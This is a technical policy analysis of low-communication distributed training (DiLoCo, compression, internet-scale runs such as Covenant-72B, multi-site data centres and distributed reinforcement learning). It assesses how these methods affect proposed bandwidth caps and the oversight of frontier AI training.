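Developers may adopt this method even if no treaty limits their networks. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, a cluster using ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With eight decoupled groups, it spent 88%. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run. If it becomes standard, a cap on traffic between groups will restrict developers less than it would have when it was drafted.

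### Compressing what the groups send

Groups can reduce traffic further by making each exchange smaller, for example by using fewer bits per number. Four bits seem to be enough. In the Google team's test, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

The other way is to send only the largest changes. In their 2025 tests, Douillard and colleagues found that this did noticeably more harm than lowering the precision. They apparently discarded the rest, which meant that many small changes pointing in the same direction round after round never reached the other groups.

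Error feedback fixes this problem. Each group keeps a record of what it calculated but did not send, and adds it to the next update. Suppose a weight should rise by 0.4 in every round and the group sends only changes larger than 1. It sends nothing in the first two rounds, then sends the full accumulated 1.2 in the third.

SparseLoCo, published in 2025, combines error feedback with rare exchanges. Rahman reports that the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, used it to compress their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. DeMo, from 2024, compresses updates in a similar way during ordinary training. It applies a cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to each chip's accumulated gradients and sends only the fastest-changing components. The rest stays on the chip and accumulates until it is large enough to send.

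Rare synchronisation reduces the number of exchanges and compression reduces the size of each, so the savings multiply. With H = 30 and 146-fold compression, traffic would fall by a factor of about 4,400. The 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart thought likely therefore looks plausible.

Compression helps less when there are many groups. Each group selects different weights to send, so the groups cannot easily add up their updates as they pass them around a ring. DeMo instead has every participant receive every other participant's selection. If compression reduced each update for Llama from 810 GB to 8.1 GB, each of eight groups would receive 57 GB per exchange instead of about 1,400 GB. With 128 groups, each would receive about 1,030 GB instead of 1,600 GB, so most of the saving would disappear unless a central server added up the updates first.

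Under the 1 GB/s limit that the US Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023, Llama's uncompressed exchange would take 27 minutes, well within the 52 minutes that 500 steps take. Under the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart propose, just sending an 8.1 GB update from one pod would take 18 hours, so the pod would have to train alone for more than 10,000 steps between exchanges. The longest interval in the 2023 DiLoCo tests was 2,000 steps.

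### Why more groups make training less efficient

Groups that train on different text change in different directions. In the Google team's runs, their net changes were almost at right angles to one another. Averaging M changes of equal length at right angles gives a change only 1/√M as long, so with 16 groups the average is about a quarter the length of a single group's change. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, then recombined them. With 16 groups, this raised the image average from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the result with eight groups.

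If the total batch stays the same, each of 16 groups also gets only a sixteenth of it, so its gradients are noisier. AdamW makes this worse because it scales the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Each group makes this estimate from its own small batch and applies it before any averaging between groups, so averaging cannot fully undo the errors. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes the loss from adding groups to this process.

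Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested the largest range, from one group to 128, on a model with 178 million weights in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* They kept total computing constant, unlike the 2023 test with 64 groups. DiLoCo's loss rose as they added groups, but it rose more slowly with their variant, IsoLoCo. IsoLoCo evens out the strength of all directions in the average change to a weight matrix when a few dominate. Google's team had tried the technique behind IsoLoCo and found that its own averaging worked better. However, Google's groups merged part of the model at almost every step, while Horoi and colleagues' groups merged the whole model every 30 steps.

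According to a joint formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their runs, each doubling of the number of groups raises the loss by roughly 0.8%, and offsetting that takes about 18% more computing. If that held up to 128 groups, matching the loss of a single-group run would take more than three times the computing. This is only an illustration, because the formula averages over small models and at most eight groups, and the penalty would probably be smaller for large models.

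The number of groups depends on where a cap applies. A developer who joins four large data centres over slow links has four groups, and the experiments suggest almost no penalty for that number. If a cap isolates every pod of 128 chips, a 16,000-chip run needs 125 groups. A limit on traffic between data centres would therefore slow training much less than the same limit applied to every pod.

### Whether larger models suffer less

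Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the weights of larger models interfere less with one another when groups average them. Another possible explanation is that larger models train best with larger batches, so each group's share of the batch contains more text and its gradients are less noisy. Neither explanation has firm experimental support.

Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated rarer exchanges better, but they tested H only up to 300, and the pattern may not hold for longer intervals. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), raising H from 100 to 1,000 made little difference to a model with 160 million weights but gave noticeably worse results at 600 million and 1.5 billion. A fixed interval may also be the wrong choice. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval during training, though its pretraining test used a model with only 215 million weights.

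Larger models have a clearer advantage in bandwidth because their training steps usually take longer, which leaves more time for each exchange. In a 2025 simulation, Douillard and colleagues found that training with infrequent communication needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep chips computing 95% of the time, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion weights. Ordinary training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s, respectively.

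### Fitting a model into one group

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Within the group of chips that trains each copy, tensor and expert traffic is as heavy as before, so each group still needs its own fast network and enough memory for a whole copy.

DiLoCo also needs somewhat more memory than ordinary training. AdamW stores two numbers for each weight besides the weight itself, and DiLoCo adds two more: the weight's value at the start of the round and the outer momentum. Storing five numbers per weight instead of three increases this part of the memory use by 66%. For Llama, the two extra numbers per weight take about 3,240 GB in total, at four bytes per number. Most of this data can be kept in the servers' ordinary memory, because the chips need only one fragment at a time.

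The requirement that each group of chips hold a full copy of the model is harder to avoid. Llama's weights, gradients and optimiser data fill at least 102 H100s by the earlier estimate, so an isolated server with eight H100s could train a model of at most about 30 billion weights. To train a larger one, several such servers would have to split a copy by layers and send activations over the slow links. Raising H would not reduce this traffic, which is about 4 GB in each direction per step for one pod's share of Llama's text. Over 500 steps it adds up to more than 2,000 GB each way, which exceeds the 1,620 GB of the exchange that DiLoCo makes less frequent. Compressing the activations would help but would further reduce quality somewhat.

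### How far the experiments reach

No published comparison combines a large model with many groups. The next table gives the highest number of groups tested near each model size in the experiments above.

| Model size (weights) | Most groups | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 128 | Horoi and colleagues |
| 2 billion | 16 | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* |
| 9 billion | 8 | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* |
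| 10 billion | 4 | Charles and colleagues |

The comparison with ordinary training that used the most compute was Google's, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,200 of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Developers have trained larger models, including INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, across separate sites, but without an otherwise identical ordinary run to compare the loss against.

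Estimates for frontier models therefore rest on extrapolation. Rahman's model of training efficiency multiplies separate penalties for long intervals, compression and the number of groups, and the penalty for the number of groups is usually the largest. The model gives an efficiency of about 80% for two groups and 15% for a run of Llama's size with 625 groups. The 80% figure looks too low, since Charles and colleagues measured no penalty for two groups at 2.4 billion weights or more. The 15% figure may also be too low, but it is for a run far outside the range of any experiment.

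## Training runs spread across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Volunteers and small companies pool their chips over the internet, while the largest AI companies link their own data centres.

### Pretraining over ordinary internet links

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024 using DiLoCo on up to 14 servers around the world, each with eight H100s. The servers trained independently for about 38 minutes (100 steps) at a time, then took 8.3 minutes on average to exchange updates as 8-bit numbers, so they spent about 82% of the time computing.

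Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, has seven times as many weights but lost less time to communication. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that each participant supplied at least eight B200 chips, held a full copy of the model and trained alone for 30 steps in a 20-minute window. Communication between participants then took 70 seconds on average, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing.

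The exchange was short because SparseLoCo, the training method, compressed the updates. It splits each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Error feedback saves the rest for later. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would need at 32-bit precision. This shrinks a full update from about 290 GB to 2 GB.

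Lidin and colleagues report bandwidth limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads per node. These limits don't quite fit the reported time of 70 seconds. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and everyone had to download all the updates, about 34 GB, which would take nine minutes at 500 Mb/s. The reported time would fit if the limit applied to each chip, because an eight-chip server could then download at 4 Gb/s.

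The downloads average about 0.2 Gb/s per server over a whole round. The 1 GB/s limit that the US Bureau of Industry and Security floated in 2023 would not have hindered this run. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s, the downloads for a single round would take three days.

The 94.5% figure also doesn't measure how fast the chips ran while computing. The batch sizes and timings imply that each B200 performed about 540 trillion operations per second, between a fifth and a quarter of its peak 16-bit speed. Meta's H100s reached about 40% of their peak when training Llama 3.1 405B.

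The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but the data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distributed training. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

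Another training run over the internet did much worse. Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first run and measured 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

### Splitting one model across the internet

Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting a server like those Covenant's participants used costs about $50 an hour, which excludes most people. Two teams have instead split a model by layers and sent activations over the internet.

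*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run that trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. The model's layers were split into seven blocks, and each of the 330 contributing machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards, held one block. The software compressed the activations about 100-fold and sent each piece of text through the seven blocks along the fastest available path. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 system, and its final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run.

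Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B, but its developers ended training after two days because of the cost. Cruz's team at Macrocosmos spread three copies of the model, which has 100 billion weights, over 48 A100s in five US data centres and compressed the activations 64-fold. While training, the chips ran about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. They also stopped for 22 minutes after every 100 minutes to synchronise, so the overall speed was closer to half that of a single site. At the run's rate of 9,000 tokens per second, training on as much text as Covenant-72B would take almost four years.

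These runs weaken the earlier objection that an isolated group must have enough memory for a whole model. Pluralis-8B is fairly good evidence against it at 8.6 billion weights. Orion shows that the traffic is manageable at 100 billion weights, but its two days of training were too few to tell whether such strong compression harms the finished model.

### The gap to frontier training

The table estimates training compute as six operations per weight per token.

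| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

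Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest training run conducted over the internet, measured by compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the compute used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But the latest internet runs have fallen behind the 20-fold trend. Their compute rose eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, frontier runs now use close to 10,000 times as much compute as internet runs.

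Epoch AI also puts the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of what Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can sustain. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but the run was already under way in December 2025, more than two months before Covenant AI announced the model. The run's batch sizes and timings imply a speed of about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1/4,000 of Fairwater's. Epoch AI may have used the chips' peak speed.

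How far internet training can grow depends mainly on who supplies the chips. Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible and uses older computing networks to estimate how large they could be. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at a speed that would allow a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would support 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

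Companies that can afford frontier training have little reason to join such a network, because their own data centres are more efficient. Cruz recalls a leading researcher describing distributed pretraining as "like fighting gravity". Training also becomes less efficient as participants are added. Extrapolating from the DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing for the same result.

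Volunteer networks can also lose the people who run them. Covenant AI has left Bittensor, the blockchain network whose Subnet 3 coordinated its training run. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) describes the plans of a successor project, Teutonic, whose published models are much smaller than a trillion parameters. One has 10 billion weights, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes another, whose 110 billion weights were still random because it had not been pretrained.

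### Data centres joined by dedicated fibre

Large AI companies spread training over several sites mainly because they need more electricity than one place can easily supply. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that even five gigawatts is hard to find at a single US location. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, which join data centres in different regions into one cluster.

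Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). Epoch AI suspects the buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has described plans for a network that would let a single training run use data centres in several of its cloud regions. OpenAI's best-known project is still a single campus in Abilene, Texas, which it planned to expand from 240 MW to 1.2 GW.

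Smaller companies have begun to sell such links. WhiteFiber joins separate data centres over 83 km of dark fibre, which is installed cable that others light with their own equipment. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the bandwidth as 136 terabits per second (Tb/s) and the round trip as 0.9 milliseconds. If two such sites trained Llama 3.1 405B together, each could add up its own gradients, then send the 810 GB total to the other in less than a tenth of a second. The transfer would fit easily within a training step, so the sites would not need DiLoCo.

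### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In a study of power constraints, Epoch AI examined whether ordinary training, with a gradient exchange at every step, could span much of the eastern United States. Its hypothetical network places a data centre beside each of 23 gas power plants, which have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and connects the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Together the sites would have 10 GW, enough for about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Running for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, these racks would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training.

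The calculation assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes that the largest useful batch grows with about the square root of the number of training tokens, which gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then has 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To slow training by no more than about 5%, the exchange must finish in a quarter of a second.

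Signal delay accounts for little of that time. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. The gradients total 144 TB at two bytes per weight, and each link has to carry about that much in each direction. At 6 petabits per second, that takes about 190 milliseconds. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

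Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The itemised estimate includes fibre and switches but not optical modules. Connecting 23 links would take about 345,000 modules at 800 Gb/s each. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per module, they would add $3.5 billion, which is still small compared with the $150 billion for the racks.

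Batch size matters more than cost. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. With a batch that size, each step of the 10 GW run would last only 0.28 seconds, so a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen training by up to 80% unless software overlapped it with computation.

Epoch AI concludes that a training run spread across many sites is technically feasible, but expects companies to build the largest single sites they can first, because separate sites need more permits, more complicated software, and links that can fail. For clusters above 10 GW, it expects companies to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

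A treaty that limited the size of each data centre would therefore not prevent very large training runs, but a limit on bandwidth between sites would at least force developers to change their training method. If each link in Epoch AI's ring could carry only 100 Tb/s, the exchange would take about 12 seconds, and each step would take up to 3.5 times as long.

### Combining large sites with low-communication training

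A developer who owns several large data centres could also use the methods used for training over the internet. With the 400-fold saving measured for Streaming DiLoCo with two groups, the links in Epoch AI's ring would need to carry an average of about 0.6 Tb/s, instead of a peak of 6,000 Tb/s. WhiteFiber's link already has more than 200 times the capacity needed for that average.

Covenant's compression would reduce traffic further. Suppose four sites train a model with a trillion weights, each step takes five seconds, and the sites exchange updates every 30 steps. Each update would be 27 GB, and each site would download the other three sites' updates every 150 seconds. That averages 4.4 Gb/s, which a 10 Gb/s business internet connection could carry. The traffic depends on model size and the number of sites, so it would be the same whether each site had a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

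No published run has combined these methods at that scale, and their effect on a trillion-weight model is uncertain. The main doubt about volunteer networks is whether they can gather enough chips, which is not a problem for a government or large company that already owns enough. To stop four such sites from training together, a cap would have to keep traffic between them well below 4 Gb/s, so the 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) limit suggested in 2023 would be too loose.

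A limit on the size of each site could affect Chinese developers more than American ones because of differences in power transmission. Epoch AI notes that the strongest US transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, while some lines in China carry more than 10 GW. Chinese developers may therefore find it easier to build one very large site, which such a limit would prevent. American companies have stronger reasons to develop multi-site training even without a limit.

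### Oversight of distributed runs

According to Rahman's summary, Kryś and colleagues identify three main governance risks: dangerous capabilities could spread to more developers, authorities could find it harder to shut down a misused or misaligned model, and oversight in general could weaken. The risks differ between the two kinds of distributed training. When a company links its own data centres, the owner is known and a government can order it to stop. The sites use hundreds of megawatts each, and laying fibre between them requires permits.

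No single party owns the hardware in an internet run, and the run can survive the loss of many participants, as Pluralis-8B did. In Agora, no participant holds the complete weights, so seizing one machine would not yield the model. Both large internet runs still relied on central services. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, and a validator program selected which updates to accept. In Agora, a single gatekeeper program admits new machines and assigns each to a block of layers. Authorities who could reach these services could probably interrupt a run without finding every participant, at least until the organisers replaced the services.

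Epoch AI points out that because models can be trained over the internet, regulators cannot expect to control those below a certain size by monitoring large data centres. Training Covenant-72B this way took about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

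## Reinforcement learning on loosely connected chips

Developers who pretrain over slow links have to change their methods and lose some efficiency. Reinforcement learning requires fewer compromises, because much of the work is inference. By one estimate, reinforcement learning now uses far more of the leading companies' computing than pretraining does.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has finished pretraining and repeats four steps:

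1. Generators, which are chips running the model much as they would for a customer, attempt tasks such as maths problems or software bugs. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A scorer grades the rollouts by checking the answer, running tests on the code or having another model judge the result.
3. A trainer calculates gradients from the rollouts and their scores, then updates the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.
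4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators.

A rollout depends only on the task and the weights, so generators don't have to communicate with one another. This is true even of methods that compare attempts. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), for example, the model attempts each problem several times, and the generators send the attempts to the trainer, which then compares their scores and reinforces those above the group's average.

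### What crosses the network

New weights make up most of the traffic. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per weight. Sending it to a distant site every 30 minutes requires about 4.4 Gb/s (8 × 10^12 bits in 1,800 seconds). Ordinary pretraining of the same model would need roughly a thousand times as much bandwidth between copies.

The returning text is much smaller. Suppose the site has 1,000 chips and each generates 2,000 tokens a second, about the rate Huawei's chips reached in their DeepSeek-R1 test. At two bytes per token, the site sends back 4 MB/s, less than a hundredth of the incoming traffic.

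A site needs to receive the weights only once, because its chips can pass them on locally. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with a 9-billion-weight model, 16 trainer chips in one data centre and eight generator chips in another. Each chip waited 7.8 seconds when every generator fetched its own copy over an ordinary network connection. When one pair of chips fetched the weights for the rest, only that pair waited, and the wait fell to 2.5 seconds.

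*Laminar* (2025), however, rejects ordinary connections to shared storage because they would add 10 to 20 seconds to every rollout, and uses RDMA links instead. That delay matters for rollouts that last a minute or two, but many now last much longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows that during one day of a Microsoft production run, the median rollout lasted 7 minutes for maths and science, 51 minutes for web research and 93 minutes for software engineering.

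### Sending only what has changed

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights stayed exactly the same from one training step to the next when rounded to the 16-bit format that generators use.

Few weights change in the generators' 16-bit copy at each step because reinforcement learning typically changes a weight by only about 0.000003. The 16-bit format can register a change only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small changes accumulate. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so the trainer would need around 13 steps in the same direction before the generators' copy changed. Larger steps would change more weights, but they made training unstable.

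Miahi and Belilovsky therefore send only the changed values and their positions. For a model with 7 billion weights, this shrank each update from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the generators still got exactly the same weights as the trainer. With 50 seconds of computing between updates, the generators needed 0.2 Gb/s instead of 20 Gb/s to stay busy 90% of the time.

Their models had at most 7 billion weights, but other teams have used the same idea on larger ones. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports savings, also lossless, of up to about 100-fold across several model sizes, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes a system for models with a trillion weights. At 100-fold compression, the trillion-weight model would need about 44 Mb/s instead of 4.4 Gb/s.

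LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also reduces traffic. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix, made of two thin matrices whose product the model adds to the original. A 7,168 × 2,048 matrix, the size used in DeepSeek-V3's experts, has 14.7 million weights. At rank 8, its add-on consists of a 7,168 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 2,048 matrix, which together have about 74,000 weights, or 200 times fewer. For a trillion weights in matrices of this size, the add-ons would take up about 10 GB at 16 bits per weight. A lower rank shrinks the add-ons further but restricts what the model can learn.

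### What stale weights cost

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch to finish, and the generators then wait for new weights. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large implementations as still synchronous, even though a few very long rollouts can leave many chips idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting generators continue with older weights while the trainer works on earlier rollouts.

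The drawback is that the model trains on attempts it might no longer make. Developers usually limit how old a rollout can be. If the trainer is on version 20 of the weights and the limit is three versions, it accepts rollouts from version 17 or later. *DORA* (2026) also corrects for the difference between versions by weighting each token by its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it.

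A lag of a few steps seems to do little harm. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that its rewards rose as fast with a lag of up to four steps as with none. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training software ROLL Flash, reports higher throughput with no loss of performance. Too much lag makes the updates noisier and can destabilise training, so *RollArt* (2025) discards rollouts beyond a set age.

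On-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and learns from a teacher's assessment of it, tolerates less delay in weight updates than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that it requires samples from the current student, and proposes sending LoRA updates to distant generators to keep them current. Lambert says that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models all use this kind of distillation, so evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning may understate the need for frequent updates.

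With long tasks, however, distance adds little to the lag. If a trainer releases new weights every 30 minutes, a 93-minute rollout that keeps its original weights is three versions behind when it finishes. A transfer of 10 or 15 minutes adds at most half a version.

### Systems that separate generators from trainers

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, using volunteers' machines as generators and a central cluster as the trainer. Relay servers distributed each 62 GB update in an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 Mb/s, while the trainer took about 22 minutes per round. The generators used weights two rounds old, and the transfers overlapped almost entirely with other work.

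Each round used 4,096 rollouts. At 10,000 tokens each, the longest target length, they would amount to only about 80 MB of text.

The finished model scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, up from 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score on a coding test rose from 66.1% to 67.8%, while its score on following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. The run shows that the method works at this size, but they did not train the same model in one place for comparison, so any loss of quality from the method is unknown.

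Companies have since used the same arrangement for commercial products. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did this. After every training step, the trainer uploaded compressed changes to the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Generators in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. Fireworks AI, which ran the generators, says there were three or four clusters and that a full copy of the weights would have been 1 TB. Fireworks sells this service, so it has an interest in presenting the method as practical, but Cursor's report independently describes the same design.

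Generators can also use different chips from the trainer. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) combined chips from Huawei, Nvidia and the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Each type of chip had its own cluster, with a 20 Gb/s link between clusters. The trainer always ran on Nvidia H800s.

| | Iluvatar BI-V150 | Huawei A910X | Nvidia H800 |
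|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute | 96 TFLOPS | 313 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 1,935 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Interconnect (probably two-way) | 64 GB/s | 392 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Cost per chip-hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |

Huawei's chip has 32% of the H800's computing power but 58% of its memory bandwidth, which matters more than computing power for generating rollouts. Per dollar of rent, the Huawei chip provides 1.7 times the H800's memory bandwidth, and the Iluvatar chip provides 2.2 times. A country with weaker chips is therefore at less of a disadvantage in generating rollouts than in pretraining.

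Li and colleagues' scheduling method raised throughput on mixed hardware by up to 48% compared with the best existing system. In a separate check over 30 training rounds, rewards rose at almost the same rate with one-step staleness as with none. Both results come from a model with 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence of the training quality of a much larger one.

### How much of frontier training this covers

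Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pretraining fell from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%, almost eight times pretraining's share. Serving customers accounts for much of the rest. As recently as June 2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

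The estimate comes from outside the companies and covers whole workloads, probably including experiments and failed runs. It does not give reinforcement learning's share of any one model's training. The total compute used to train one model can be fairly small. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning.

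There is less evidence on how much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generation. In INTELLECT-2, generators did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or 82% of the total. If the trainer had used every generated token once, generation would have been only a quarter of the total, because generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six. A ratio of 4.5 implies that the generators produced about 13 tokens for each one the trainer used, unless the figure counts the chips' capacity instead of the work they did. Some of the extra generation came from problems that INTELLECT-2 discarded because all 16 attempts received the same score, which teaches the model nothing under GRPO.

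Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips run less efficiently when generating. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. If generators ran at 5% and the trainer at 30%, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time even if the trainer used every generated token. Scoring adds more inference when another model is the judge. A range of roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of chip time seems reasonable, though it is based on one published run and assumed speeds.

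### What this means for caps

A generator receives tasks and returns text, as a customer-facing server does. Cursor ran rollouts and customer traffic on the same pool of chips. The main difference in network traffic is that a generator needs a steady supply of new weights, while an ordinary service needs them only when its operator changes the model.

The next table shows how long updating a trillion-weight model would take under three limits: the 1 GB/s that the US Bureau of Industry and Security floated in 2023, the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, and Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s.

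| Update | Size | 1 GB/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1,000 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days | 93 days |
| Compressed changes, or LoRA of rank 8 | 10 GB | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| LoRA of rank 1 | 1.3 GB | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The loosest limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, but the tightest would be a serious obstacle because a generator could receive compressed changes only about once a day, or some 90 times in three months. By comparison, Miahi and Belilovsky's much smaller experiments ran for 400 steps. A developer could collect more rollouts before each update, or use a very small LoRA add-on if that were enough for what the model had to learn.

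Exemptions could weaken even a tight bandwidth limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model onto a server requires more than 1 MB/s, so allowing inference means exempting model loading. A developer could deliver new weights under the same exemption unless the rules also limited how often it could be used.

Limits on link speed or domain size would do less to stop generation. The Iluvatar chips that Li and colleagues used have less than a sixth of the H800's interconnect bandwidth, yet two of them could run a copy of the 8-billion-weight model.

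If a cap slowed pretraining but not reinforcement learning, developers would probably shift more effort to reinforcement learning. Some researchers want to use pretraining loss as a limit, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital reports his figures for three Claude Sonnet models, whose scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 although their pretraining loss was nearly the same. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning and create new safety risks.

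### What still needs a cluster

A generator has to be large enough to run the model. The trillion-weight model's weights alone fill 13 H100s, so each copy needs two eight-chip servers. One server with eight Blackwell chips could hold a copy, since it has about 1.5 TB of memory. Eight of Huawei's 910C chips have just over 1 TB, which leaves almost no room for the working memory that long rollouts need. A cap of eight chips per domain would therefore be inconvenient for some generators, but a cap of 72 would not.

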